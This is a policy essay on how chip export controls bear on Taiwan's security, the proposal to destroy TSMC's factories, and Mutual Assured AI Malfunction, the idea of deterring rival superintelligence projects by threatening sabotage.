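An attack on Taiwan would do less harm to American AI once the fabs TSMC is building in Arizona can work without the island. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted that the United States would reach any meaningful independence before 2030. A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI by attacking Taiwan would have a reason to act before the United States reached that independence, a situation that scholars of preventive war call a closing window.

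If an attack stopped Taiwan's chip production, the chips already installed in American data centres would keep working. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Huawei would need more than 25 years to match the computing power that Nvidia is shipping this year. The gap would eventually narrow as Huawei expanded and American chips aged. For the first few years, though, an attack would mostly stop the American lead from growing. Beijing might want even that, but it would gain much less than it would from catching up.

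American dependence on Taiwanese chips is also falling slowly. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, the Trump administration aims to reach its 40 per cent target for American-made chips by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Taiwan has called a different and larger goal, moving 40 per cent of its own chip capacity to the United States, "impossible". Stimson Center analysts expect American fabs to supplement Taiwanese production for the foreseeable future, not replace it. If China has many years in which an attack would still hurt American AI, it has less reason to hurry.

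Waiting could even help Beijing. Pham and Scholten argue that once the United States can make its own chips, it will be less willing to defend Taiwan. China would then have lost its chance to damage American AI but would have better odds of taking the island. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves say that unification matters more to Beijing than chips do. The chance to damage American AI is a good reason to attack early only if Chinese leaders think that AI will soon decide the whole rivalry.

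### Fear of an American lead in AGI

Officials and AI executives in Washington often say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, would give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese chip hardware, warned in 2025 that Beijing might come to believe this too. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he argues that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, they might take action against the island that they "would not otherwise have considered".

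Triolo goes further than Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who treat AI as an extra incentive on top of an old political quarrel. In Triolo's scenario, fear of American AI could start a crisis by itself, even if the fear were unjustified. Nobody will know exactly when a model has reached AGI, and outsiders will know even less if the leading companies keep their best systems private. Triolo therefore wants the two governments to hold talks about AGI, companies to publish their model weights, and Washington to consider loosening controls on hardware for running models, as a way to build confidence.

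However, an attack on Taiwan would do little to stop an AGI that was only weeks away. The American company would train it on chips already in its data centres, and new chips take months to make and install. A government that feared an immediate breakthrough would do better to target the data centres. Attacking Taiwan makes more sense if Beijing expects a race of several years in which each new generation of chips matters.

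There is little evidence that Chinese leaders think about AGI this way. Triolo believes that officials in Beijing know of the American talk about a decisive advantage but have probably not thought through what it implies. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi considers AGI imminent. They say China is concentrating on applying AI, for example in robotics, and is experimenting with routes to advanced AI other than large language models. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan*, a report on a congressional hearing in September 2025, offers slight evidence to the contrary. It lists Chinese state media among those who increasingly expect AGI by 2029, and suggests that Beijing might accept a global depression if China emerged far stronger. But state media are a poor guide to what China's top leaders believe, and the point about a depression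 is the reporter's speculation.

Still, all of this evidence dates from 2025, and leaders can change their minds in less time than it takes to build a chip industry. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think rapid progress in American labs, continued controls and alarming speeches in Washington could change minds in Beijing. Their warning is about what Beijing might come to believe, so its present lack of interest in AGI is only partly reassuring.

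### What changes if China catches up

The danger described so far comes from controls that work. For it to arise, Chinese leaders would have to believe that China was falling too far behind to recover and that it had little to lose from a halt in Taiwanese chip production. Both beliefs are less likely if the controls fail, though much depends on how they fail.

If the restrictions fail because chips leak through, Chinese companies still rely on Taiwan, only less openly. The Nvidia chips they smuggle in or rent abroad come almost entirely from TSMC's factories. A war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of new chips, and the United States would surely end the rentals as well. The leaks therefore preserve part of the silicon shield, and the Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres will remove some of that protection if it works.

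Taiwan would probably be safest if Chinese models matched American ones through distillation and clever engineering while Chinese chips stayed years behind. China would then have no urgent need to slow the United States, and it would still need foreign chips to serve its users.

Pham and Scholten worry that China will learn to make advanced chips by itself. They think people who speak of a silicon shield give too much credit to TSMC alone. In their account, the whole network of suppliers behind TSMC restrains China. The network includes ASML, the German firms that make its lasers and mirrors, and the American companies that write chip-design software. They call it the "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. China could conquer Taiwan and still lack the rest of the network. Russia, by contrast, could sell its oil to other buyers after invading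 Ukraine, so its large trade with Europe did little to prevent the invasion.

A threat to cut China off from these suppliers deters it only until the United States carries it out. When Washington imposes the restrictions in peacetime, Chinese companies have to look for replacements, and each one they find reduces the damage a later war would do to them. If they replace the whole network, the United States will have lost its economic deterrent. China's motive for invading would also change. It would no longer fear falling behind, but it could take a commanding lead if its own fabs were running while Taiwan's were out of action. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that an invasion could in this way give China a decisive advantage in AI.

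Such a China is some way off. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that it will not have a working extreme ultraviolet machine before 2030. They admit that their case assumes the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over the short and long term. Someone who expects the greatest danger in the next few years could reasonably prefer a technological edge now and accept a weaker deterrent later. Pham and Scholten propose narrowing the controls to technology with direct military uses and stating the conditions for lifting them.

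Lifting the controls might not restore China's old dependence, either, because Beijing now expects that any relaxation may be temporary. For this reason, Bresnick argued for strict controls in June 2026, less than a year after he had warned about the danger to Taiwan. He said they would add little to China's push for self-sufficiency but would do real harm to its AI development. So even if the controls have made Taiwan less safe, lifting them might not make it safer.

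### Pressure short of invasion

An amphibious invasion is the hardest way for China to put pressure on Taiwan. China could start with a quarantine, in which its coast guard stops and inspects selected ships on the pretext of enforcing customs or safety rules. A blockade would go further. China's navy and air force would close the island's ports and airspace, which states generally treat as an act of war. China could also seize outlying islands such as Kinmen and Matsu, which Taiwan governs but which lie close to the Chinese coast.

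In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) imagine how China could use such measures to win control of TSMC without an invasion. In their scenario, China begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027. It orders aircraft to land first at Xiamen or Quanzhou, on the mainland, and ships to stop for inspection. Xi personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe, and that coal and gas shipments for the power stations supplying the fabs are safe too. But insurers warn shipping companies to stay away, the island's food and fuel run low, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. In August a Chinese state fund and SMIC offer to buy 51 per cent of the company, which at that price would cost about $153 billion. If Taipei agrees, Beijing will guarantee safe passage to the island. If Taipei refuses, the exercises may go on for months.

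China could raise or lower this pressure from day to day, and the United States might have to fire first to break it. Collins and Erickson nevertheless consider the scenario unlikely. TSMC's employees might refuse to work for a Chinese owner, or work badly on purpose, and a leading-edge fab could not run with much of either. Taiwan's government could take a "golden share", which carries a veto over any takeover. American courts and regulators could try to cancel a forced sale, and would have some power to do so because American investors held 41 per cent of the company's Taipei-listed shares when the article appeared. A later Baker Institute (2024) paper calls a coerced takeover of TSMC the "Silicon Škoda Works" scenario, after the Czech arms maker that Germany gained in 1939 without fighting.

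Chips keep leaving Taiwan throughout the Collins and Erickson scenario, so American AI would not slow down at first, but Beijing would gain a say in who received the chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, suggests that China could ask for less, using a blockade or the capture of an outlying island to bargain for looser export controls or for access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. A government that mainly resented the controls would find this much more attractive than an invasion, because it could stop at any point and might get the chips it wanted. It would risk misjudging the American response. Pham and Scholten believe that the supplier network also deters such measures, but that it works best against a full invasion.

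China could also launch a cyberattack on the fabs. In August 2018, a virus that came in with a new machine halted several TSMC fabs for up to three days, although it wasn't aimed at the company. A deliberate attack could do more damage, and Beijing could deny responsibility. But unless the attack ruined the machines, it would probably cause a delay rather than a lasting loss. A short delay would do little to help China catch up in AI, and it would encourage TSMC's customers to move production elsewhere.

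### Evidence on Beijing's intentions

According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) Annual Threat Assessment, published in March, Chinese leaders "do not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. The agencies judge that these leaders would rather gain control of Taiwan without force and know that an invasion could easily fail. The assessment lists several things that Beijing will weigh before deciding on military action, including the readiness of its forces, Taiwanese politics and whether the United States would intervene, but chips are not among them. The closest it comes to the argument of Powers-Riggs and Bresnick is a remark that China believes Washington uses Taiwan to hold back China's rise.

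This was a change in emphasis. Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat* notes that the 2024 and 2025 assessments described China's growing capabilities without judging whether it planned to attack. Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had said only months earlier that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. That is compatible with the new assessment, which concerns China's plans rather than its ability. Brent Sadler, a retired navy captain quoted by Fox News, objected that intentions can change overnight while forces take years to build. The National Interest (2026) criticized the assessment for hedging on which kind of Taiwan crisis is most likely, a serious gap if Beijing prefers a quarantine or blockade.

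By October, American officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Xi's purges have disrupted the armed forces and left a seven-member military commission with only two active members, one of them Xi. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. If President Lai Ching-te's party wins again, the officials expect the danger to rise, and one of them expects that to happen in 2028.

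Forecasts that look further ahead are gloomier. McKinney and Harris (2024) judged an invasion likely within ten years because most of what once deterred Beijing had weakened and Beijing expected less and less benefit from restraint. They attributed these changes to developments inside China, Taiwanese politics and worsening relations with Washington. Export controls may have contributed to the worsening relations, but so have many other disputes.

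The case that politics comes first is therefore strong, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick accept it. If the controls make war more likely, they probably do so by giving Beijing one more reason for a decision it would make mainly on other grounds. Even this smaller effect could matter around 2028 and 2029, when Taiwan will have voted, TSMC's third Arizona fab will probably still be unfinished, and the American AI industry will still depend on the island. If China did act then, outsiders would struggle to tell how much chips had influenced the decision.

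Chips could also affect Beijing's estimate of whether the United States would fight. Lyle Goldstein, who like McCallion argues for American restraint, thinks TSMC's quarter-trillion-dollar investment in Arizona could draw the United States into a war. In *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) writes that the investment may come to look like a large bribe that ties American industry to a Taiwanese company and so gives Washington a reason to defend the island. He considers that a bad reason to fight a nuclear power near its own coast.

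Pham and Scholten fear nearly the opposite, that American factories will make Washington less willing to defend Taiwan. Goldstein has the better case for the next few years, because chips made in Arizona still need Taiwanese packaging and research, so each new fab adds to what the United States would lose in a war. If the Arizona complex can ever run without Taiwan, Pham and Scholten will be closer to the truth, and Beijing will have less reason to expect American intervention.

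## The proposal to destroy Taiwan's chip factories rather than let them be captured

The prospect of American intervention may not deter China from invading Taiwan if Beijing doubts that the United States would fight. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed a threat that does not depend on American forces, which is that Taiwan would destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The paper appeared in the US Army War College's journal and was the college's most downloaded paper of 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics. American politicians soon took up the idea, though often for a different purpose.

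### Why they doubted military deterrence

A government can deter an invader by denial, which means persuading it that the invasion would fail, or by punishment, which means persuading it that even a successful invasion would leave it worse off. For decades the United States protected Taiwan mainly by denial. President Truman put a fleet between the island and the mainland in 1950, and President Clinton sent two aircraft-carrier groups to the area in 1996. China then invested heavily in anti-ship missiles.

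McKinney and Harris thought that by 2021 China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with contacts in the navy told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. This is one anonymous person's account of a goal, and other specialists see the military balance differently. Cliff (2022) said on *Broken Nest*, a War College podcast named after McKinney and Harris's paper, that China could not yet take the island.

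McKinney and Harris expected any attempt to restore a clear American advantage to start an arms race that Washington could not easily win. They thought a threat to bomb the Chinese mainland would be weak, because Beijing could reasonably doubt that a US president would risk nuclear war over Taiwan. They also believed that Beijing was finding it harder to wait, since fewer and fewer Taiwanese wanted unification. They therefore looked for penalties that the United States and Taiwan could impose without an American war against China.

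### What they proposed

The paper's title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. McKinney and Harris also drew on a conversation in 1975, when Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he would not take Taiwan back yet even if the Americans offered it, because it was "not wantable". They wanted to make Taiwan unwantable again, with several penalties:

- Taiwan would buy weapons suited to resisting a landing, such as mobile anti-ship missiles and sea mines, and would prepare its people for civil disobedience and guerrilla war.
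- Taiwan would destroy TSMC's factories and fire missiles at chip factories on the mainland, including SMIC's plant in Shanghai.
- The United States would lead its allies in cutting off chip exports to China and in wider economic sanctions.
- Japan, South Korea and Australia would build up their forces, perhaps with American consent to acquire nuclear weapons.

The proposal paired these threats with reassurance. Washington would state plainly that it did not support Taiwanese independence, so that Beijing would not fear that waiting meant losing the island for good. The United States could later withdraw from some vulnerable bases in Japan, but only once the threatened penalties were credible.

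McKinney and Harris wrote that no single penalty would be enough, and McKinney later complained that critics discussed only the chips. Much of the argument does depend on the chips, though. Chinese factories made only 6 per cent of the chips China used in 2020, and TSMC was China's most important supplier. McKinney and Harris argued that losing TSMC would paralyse Chinese high-tech industry during the war and damage the economy for years afterwards. They expected the Communist Party's leaders to fear this outcome because the party bases its claim to rule largely on economic growth.

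### Making the threat believable

According to Defense Priorities, the strength of a deterrent depends on how severe the threatened harm is and how likely the threatener is to inflict it. Taiwan's threat to destroy its chip factories is severe but hard to believe. Once Chinese troops have landed, the threat has already failed to deter them, and carrying it out would wreck Taiwan's most valuable industry without stopping the invasion. A Taiwanese government might well decide to leave the factories standing, and Beijing could anticipate this.

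McKinney and Harris suggested taking the decision out of the government's hands with a mechanism that would act once an invasion was confirmed. In a December 2021 podcast about their paper, McKinney described it as a device that would destroy the equipment automatically. Taiwan's leaders could also announce in advance that they would never let an enemy capture the industry, which would make backing down embarrassing. The paper cites a precedent from the Second World War, when Sweden threatened to wreck the iron mines that Germany wanted.

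An automatic device would still need somebody to decide what counts as a confirmed invasion, and a mistake would destroy the factories for nothing. If Taiwan's leaders could stop the device, Beijing might expect them to, but if they couldn't, it would destroy the factories even if a ceasefire were hours away. The device also would not protect against a quarantine, a blockade or a forced sale of TSMC's shares, so it might encourage China to use those methods instead.

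### Deterring an invasion or keeping the factories from China

*Broken Nest* proposes destroying the factories to deter China from invading, whereas American politicians often want to destroy them so that China cannot use them. In a debate on the War College's podcast (McKinney, Harris and Chan, 2022), Harris stressed that the paper assumes China buys chips from Taiwan and would suffer without them, not that China wants Taiwan for its chips. He said that Taiwanese leaders already treat the industry as a way to bring other countries to the island's defence, and that he wanted the industry to become a "commitment device to keep China out".

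The two purposes require different policies. Deterrence requires a public threat, which succeeds only if nobody has to carry it out. A plan to keep the factories from China matters only after deterrence has failed, and it can stay secret. It may not require destroying anything if the factories would stop working under Chinese control anyway.

The purposes can also support each other. Taiwan would gain little from destroying its own factories during an invasion, but the United States might want to destroy them to keep China from gaining control of the world's chip supply, so Beijing could find an American threat easier to believe. However, McKinney and Harris say their strategy "hinges on" the United States doing nothing that China would regard as an act of war. Beijing would surely regard the American bombing of factories it had just occupied as one. A politician who promises that the United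 States will destroy TSMC therefore gives up what McKinney and Harris saw as the main advantage of their plan.

### What officials have said

Robert O'Brien, President Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, told Semafor in March 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories "fall into Chinese hands". He said controlling them would make China "like the new OPEC of silicon chips", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting countries. O'Brien also compared destroying the factories to Britain's 1940 attack on the French fleet, which sank ships to keep them from Germany after France surrendered. The comparison is more about denying China an asset than about deterring an invasion.

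At a Milken Institute conference in May 2023, Seth Moulton, a Democratic member of Congress, said the United States should deter China by telling it that "if you invade Taiwan, we're going to blow up TSMC", Taiwan News reported. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official on the same panel, immediately objected that this would do enormous damage to the world economy. According to Hioe's *Bad Taiwan Takes*, Moulton acknowledged that the Taiwanese did not much like the idea. Taiwan's defence minister at the time, Chiu Kuo-cheng, rejected any bombing of facilities in Taiwan, even for defensive purposes.

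Elbridge Colby has supported the idea most persistently. He worked on defence strategy in Trump's first administration. In May 2023, as a private analyst, he wrote that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched". He added that the choice was "not just a Taiwanese decision", because the factories mattered too much to everyone else. In 2024 he called "disabling or destroying TSMC" the least that should happen if China was taking over the island. In another post, cited in The Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*, he wrote that Taiwan would show a lack of resolve if it was unwilling to destroy TSMC's factories itself.

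Trump chose Colby in December 2024 to run policy at the Pentagon, and Colby took office the following April. He made all these statements before taking office, so they are evidence of his personal views and not of American policy. His 2024 wording could also mean shutting the factories down without bombing them.

The Trump administration has good reason not to want the factories destroyed. In January 2026, its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in Davos that a blockade of Taiwan or the destruction of its chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse", according to The Straits Times. He was explaining why the United States should depend less on the island. But if American officials believe this, Beijing has some reason to doubt that they would destroy the factories themselves.

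### Whether China could run the captured factories

The most direct reply to O'Brien and Colby is that destroying the factories would be unnecessary. *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Washington could make the factories useless to China by stopping American companies from supplying and servicing them. Among these companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that deposit thin layers of material on wafers or etch them, and KLA makes tools that find tiny defects. Under an embargo, China would struggle to maintain the captured machines, and the factories would fall further behind every year.

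China would also need the factories' staff. Evertiq's *ASML* points out that the newest lithography machines require many technicians, who would probably not stay in Taiwan during an invasion. Some engineers would stay, willingly or not. But few engineers understand more than a part of the process, and a factory that lost many of them at once would have trouble keeping its yields up, even with every spare part in stock.

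This argument is strong for the leading-edge factories but weaker for Taiwan's older ones, because SMIC already runs comparable machines and has engineers who know them. An embargo also works slowly, because the factories keep some chemicals and spare parts in stock, and China could take parts from one machine to keep another going. China could also study the captured extreme ultraviolet machines, and its engineers might learn something even from broken ones.

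An embargo would also be hard to sustain politically. If the factories survived an invasion, Apple, Nvidia and many others would badly want them running again, and Beijing could offer chips in exchange for parts and servicing. Western governments might refuse for a year and then give in. O'Brien's fear of a Chinese chip cartel makes most sense in this situation. If the United States destroyed the factories, Beijing would lose this leverage, but nobody could get chips from Taiwan for years.

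If Beijing already expects a conquest to stop the factories, the threat to destroy them adds little to deterrence either. McKinney and colleagues responded to this in the podcast debate, where Harris said he wanted "guaranteed disablement" because incidental damage to the factories was only a possibility. This is a fair point, since Chinese leaders might hope to capture the factories intact and restore production through negotiation. The threat would remove that hope, but it would otherwise add little to what China would lose by invading.

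### Whether Beijing would care enough

The Council on Foreign Relations also denies that chips weigh heavily in Beijing's decision whether to invade. China claimed Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry, and the think tank argues that Beijing would want unification just as much if Taiwan were a poor farming society. On this view, if Chinese leaders ever order an invasion, they will already have accepted the economic damage.

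Eric Chan, a strategist at US Air Force headquarters, took a similar position in the 2022 debate. He thought the plan might have worked on Xi Jinping's predecessors, but Xi had knowingly harmed China's economy for political ends with his crackdowns on Hong Kong, technology companies and private tutoring. Chan thought the party would fear losing food and fuel imports more than losing chips. He also noted that TSMC's headquarters is about seven miles from a likely landing site, so the fighting would probably wreck the nearby factories even if nobody intended it. Cliff agreed that the threat to destroy the factories would not dramatically change Beijing's calculations. A war would already put at risk nearly all of China's goods exports to the United States and Japan, which were worth more than $600 billion a year.

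McKinney and Harris replied that Xi has other goals besides unification. The party has promised to turn China into a modern socialist power by 2049, and McKinney argued that it could not keep this promise without reliable access to chips. He pointed out that China accounted for about a third of world demand for chips, while Chinese companies supplied only a tenth of what the country needed. Harris cited a *New York Times* report that American intelligence officials believed Xi worried about keeping access to Taiwanese chips. The two men claimed that the whole set of penalties, rather than the loss of TSMC alone, might make Chinese leaders postpone an invasion, and McKinney hoped the delay would last about ten years.

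Cliff doubted that any outsider could work out whether the penalties were large enough. China already trades with Taiwan and invests there, so formal unification would bring it few material benefits. The value of unification is mostly symbolic, and nobody can say how much economic damage a leader would accept for a place in history. Cliff thought Beijing would accept almost any loss if it believed it was about to lose Taiwan permanently. He still considered the proposal worth taking seriously, because anything that adds to China's losses from a war helps a little, but he wanted the United States to rely mainly on its ability to defeat an invasion. Chan wanted a more drastic threat, to destroy much of China's navy and missile forces. When Harris pressed him, he conceded that this would mean a world war.

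The threat to destroy the factories has become a weaker deterrent since this debate. When McKinney and Harris wrote, China could still buy most of what TSMC made. If Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right that export controls have since left China with less to lose from a halt in production, a Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI might welcome a device that guaranteed the factories' destruction. The controls thus undermine the *Broken Nest* plan, which relies on China's dependence on Taiwanese chips.

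### The harm to Taiwan

Taiwan would bear much of the harm from this threat, starting before any war. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that talk of destroying the factories helps Beijing persuade the Taiwanese that Washington sees them as pawns. Chinese officials have used such talk this way. In March 2023, China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused Washington of a secret "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". In Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block' the US would* (2025), a Chinese government spokesman responded to Colby's remarks by saying that some Americans would rather destroy TSMC than lose it. Hioe found it strange that Colby had endorsed Moulton's idea by reposting a clip from Carl Zha, a commentator sympathetic to Beijing. The clip suited Colby, who wanted to promote the threat, and Beijing's sympathisers, who wanted the Taiwanese to hear it.

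The think tank also fears that the threat would make the Taiwanese less willing to fight, since people may not risk their lives for a country that its ally plans to ruin. McKinney and Harris answer that losing the factories would be far less devastating to Taiwan than a war between the United States and China fought on and around the island. This is true, but many Taiwanese would also compare losing the factories with surrender. If Taiwan surrendered with its factories intact, people might at least keep their jobs, whereas under the *Broken Nest* plan they could lose both their independence and the core of their economy. The plan therefore makes Taiwan's defeat worse for the Taiwanese as well as for Beijing, which could encourage some Taiwanese to settle with China before it attacks.

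The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan needs advanced chips to build the missiles that would inflict losses on China. This objection matters only in a long war, since Taiwan would fight the first weeks with weapons it already had. The article argues for a chip embargo against China instead, which would do much of the same harm and leave the factories standing.

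### Disabling machines and evacuating engineers

Governments could also try to keep the factories from China without blowing them up. According to reports from May 2024, ASML and TSMC can disable the most advanced machines. Unnamed sources told The Japan Times (2024) that American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. They said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down, and that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

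Disabling the machines would kill nobody and would not require an American attack. If the companies could later restore them, a false alarm would halt production for weeks or months rather than destroy the industry. That makes the threat more believable than one to destroy the factories, but also less frightening, since Beijing could hope to negotiate a restart. It is also unclear who would give the order. ASML is a private company under Dutch law with customers in China, while the machines belong to TSMC and are in Taiwan. The American, Dutch and Taiwanese governments might disagree about when to act and would have to settle this before a crisis.

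McKinney and Harris's original plan included evacuating skilled chip workers. The United States and its allies would promise them refuge and arrange with Taipei to get them out quickly. McKinney argued that a country can rebuild factories, given time, but needs experienced people to do it. Evacuated engineers could help expand production at TSMC's plants in Arizona, which would preserve some of the industry for the rest of the world, and their absence would make the captured factories harder to run.

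The great weakness of evacuating the engineers is timing. They would have to leave before fighting or a blockade closed the airports, when nobody could be sure that an invasion was coming. An early evacuation could cause panic and suggest to Beijing that Taiwan expected to lose. The government would also look bad if it flew out some of the island's best-paid workers while asking everyone else to prepare for guerrilla war. The engineers have families, and many might refuse to go.

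Disabling the machines and evacuating key staff would probably keep the leading-edge factories out of production under Chinese control for years. Bombing the factories would make this somewhat more certain but would do Taiwan much more harm. Neither option is likely to deter Beijing much, because TSMC's chairman had already said publicly in 2022 that an invader could not operate the company's factories. He said in the same interview that a war over Taiwan would leave only losers (Hetzner, 2022, *Apple chipmaker boss Mark Liu warns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would*).

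## Threats to sabotage or strike a rival's AI programme, and the alternative of restraint

Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would hurt the United States and its allies as well as China. A government that wanted to slow only its rival would target the rival's own laboratories, data centres and chip plants. Washington might consider this if Chinese AI kept catching up despite the export controls. Beijing might consider it if the controls worked and an American company seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Most writers assume that the United States is ahead and China is threatening to attack, but they think much the same reasoning would apply if the roles were reversed.

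### Measures beyond trade rules

The mildest next step for Washington would be wider sanctions. It could freeze the assets of Chinese AI companies, bar them from payments in dollars and threaten to do the same to foreign firms that rent them chips. Labs that train in overseas data centres, as Moonshot does, would suffer most. But such sanctions would only add to the pressure from existing export controls, and China could again respond by withholding minerals.

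Attacks on the AI programme itself would go much further. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), ranks the forms that a Chinese attack on American AI might take, from the mildest to the most severe:

- cyberattacks on data centres and on training runs, the long computations that produce a model
- sabotage on the ground that nobody can trace to Beijing
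- assassinations of leading researchers
- missile strikes on data centres and their power supply
- nuclear attacks, either on that infrastructure or high above the country, where the explosion would ruin electronics of every kind

Delaney thinks China is much less likely to take the severe measures than the mild ones. Governments already carry out cyberattacks on each other, but a missile strike on another nuclear power's civilian data centres would break with all accepted conduct. He adds that such a strike would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

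An attack on chip plants would work more slowly than one on data centres, because the rival's existing chips would keep running. But an attack on Chinese plants might cut off new chips for years, because China would need foreign machines to rebuild the plants. Beijing would have to attack Taiwan to hit the plants that supply American AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on the threat of such attacks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

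The argument is that governments would have two reasons to fear a rival that was about to build superintelligence. The rival might use it to invent weapons that made everyone else's nuclear forces useless, or might lose control of it, in which case the AI itself could threaten every country. Other governments would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded. They probably could, because training a leading model takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, and most AI companies guard their secrets poorly. A government that expected its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance would have little reason to make one.

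The three men thought the world was already approaching this situation, but that governments would have to work to keep it stable. They proposed a series of escalating steps. A worried state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. After each step the rival would have a chance to back down, and the attacker could see whether that step had been enough.

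To keep a dispute from escalating, governments would tell each other in advance which AI projects they could not tolerate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and would eventually allow inspections. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals took it for a bid for dominance. This last measure follows from the theory because rivals have most to fear from a project they cannot stop, even though it asks a government to leave one of its most valuable industries open to attack.

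The strategy also includes export controls, and its deterrence depends on them. Sabotage is a useful threat only while advanced AI needs many chips in a few known places. A Chinese lab that trains on smuggled chips is harder to watch, and if it rents chips in Malaysia, sabotaging them means attacking a third country. So if the controls fail because labs smuggle chips or rent them abroad, threats of sabotage also become less effective.

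### Where to draw the line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, published David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* in 2025. The paper tests the proposal against the general theory of deterrence and lists seven conditions. A state making a threat needs a red line that its rival must cross to carry out the forbidden act, that outsiders can monitor, and that the state can explain clearly. It needs both the means and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must be weighing the two.

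The main red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. Critics doubt that anyone could tell when this had begun, because companies hand over research to AI gradually and a model that improves at ordinary programming also improves at AI research. A government could move towards full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI also thinks that a line drawn at full automation comes dangerously late, leaving little time before a decisive advantage.

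Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can see a chip plant or a large data centre far more easily than they can judge what a model can do. But a line there would stop all advanced AI development, not just reckless projects, and many existing data centres would presumably already be over it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Governments could also clarify their limits through talks or, if talks failed, through the first mild acts of sabotage.

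The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone recognises an attack on a power grid as hostile, while training an AI model is ordinary business. A vague threat against ordinary business could frighten companies away from harmless projects or fail to stop dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

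A state that uses sabotage as a warning also needs the victim to know who did it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including certainty about who launched an attack, and find that MAIM lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs no such certainty, since a state can fear sabotage without knowing who will commit it. They are right that a state can fear an unknown attacker, but an untraceable attack is a poor way for Beijing to tell Washington where its limits are, because Washington might blame another country or mistake the attack for an accident.

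### Detecting a dangerous project in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, examines two mistakes a government could make when monitoring a rival's AI programme. It could mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, for instance, Washington might think it was racing for superintelligence and sabotage the project. A government could also miss a real breakthrough and do nothing until it was too late.

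Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres fairly well, but better algorithms leave no comparable physical evidence. Arnold cites DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Spying could also worsen relations, because an agent who learns about a lab's progress may also steal its methods. Each government would then have more reason to hide its work and suspect the other.

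A government close to an AI breakthrough might expect its rival to attack, and so strike the rival's forces or AI projects first. The rival could reason the same way. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, warned in 2025 that MAIM could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the warning and doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

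Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most forecasts, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and respond. Delaney also thinks the speed of progress matters a great deal. China may notice too late if progress is very fast, but if it is slow, China can probably keep up and the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. MAIM is most likely to work at speeds in between.

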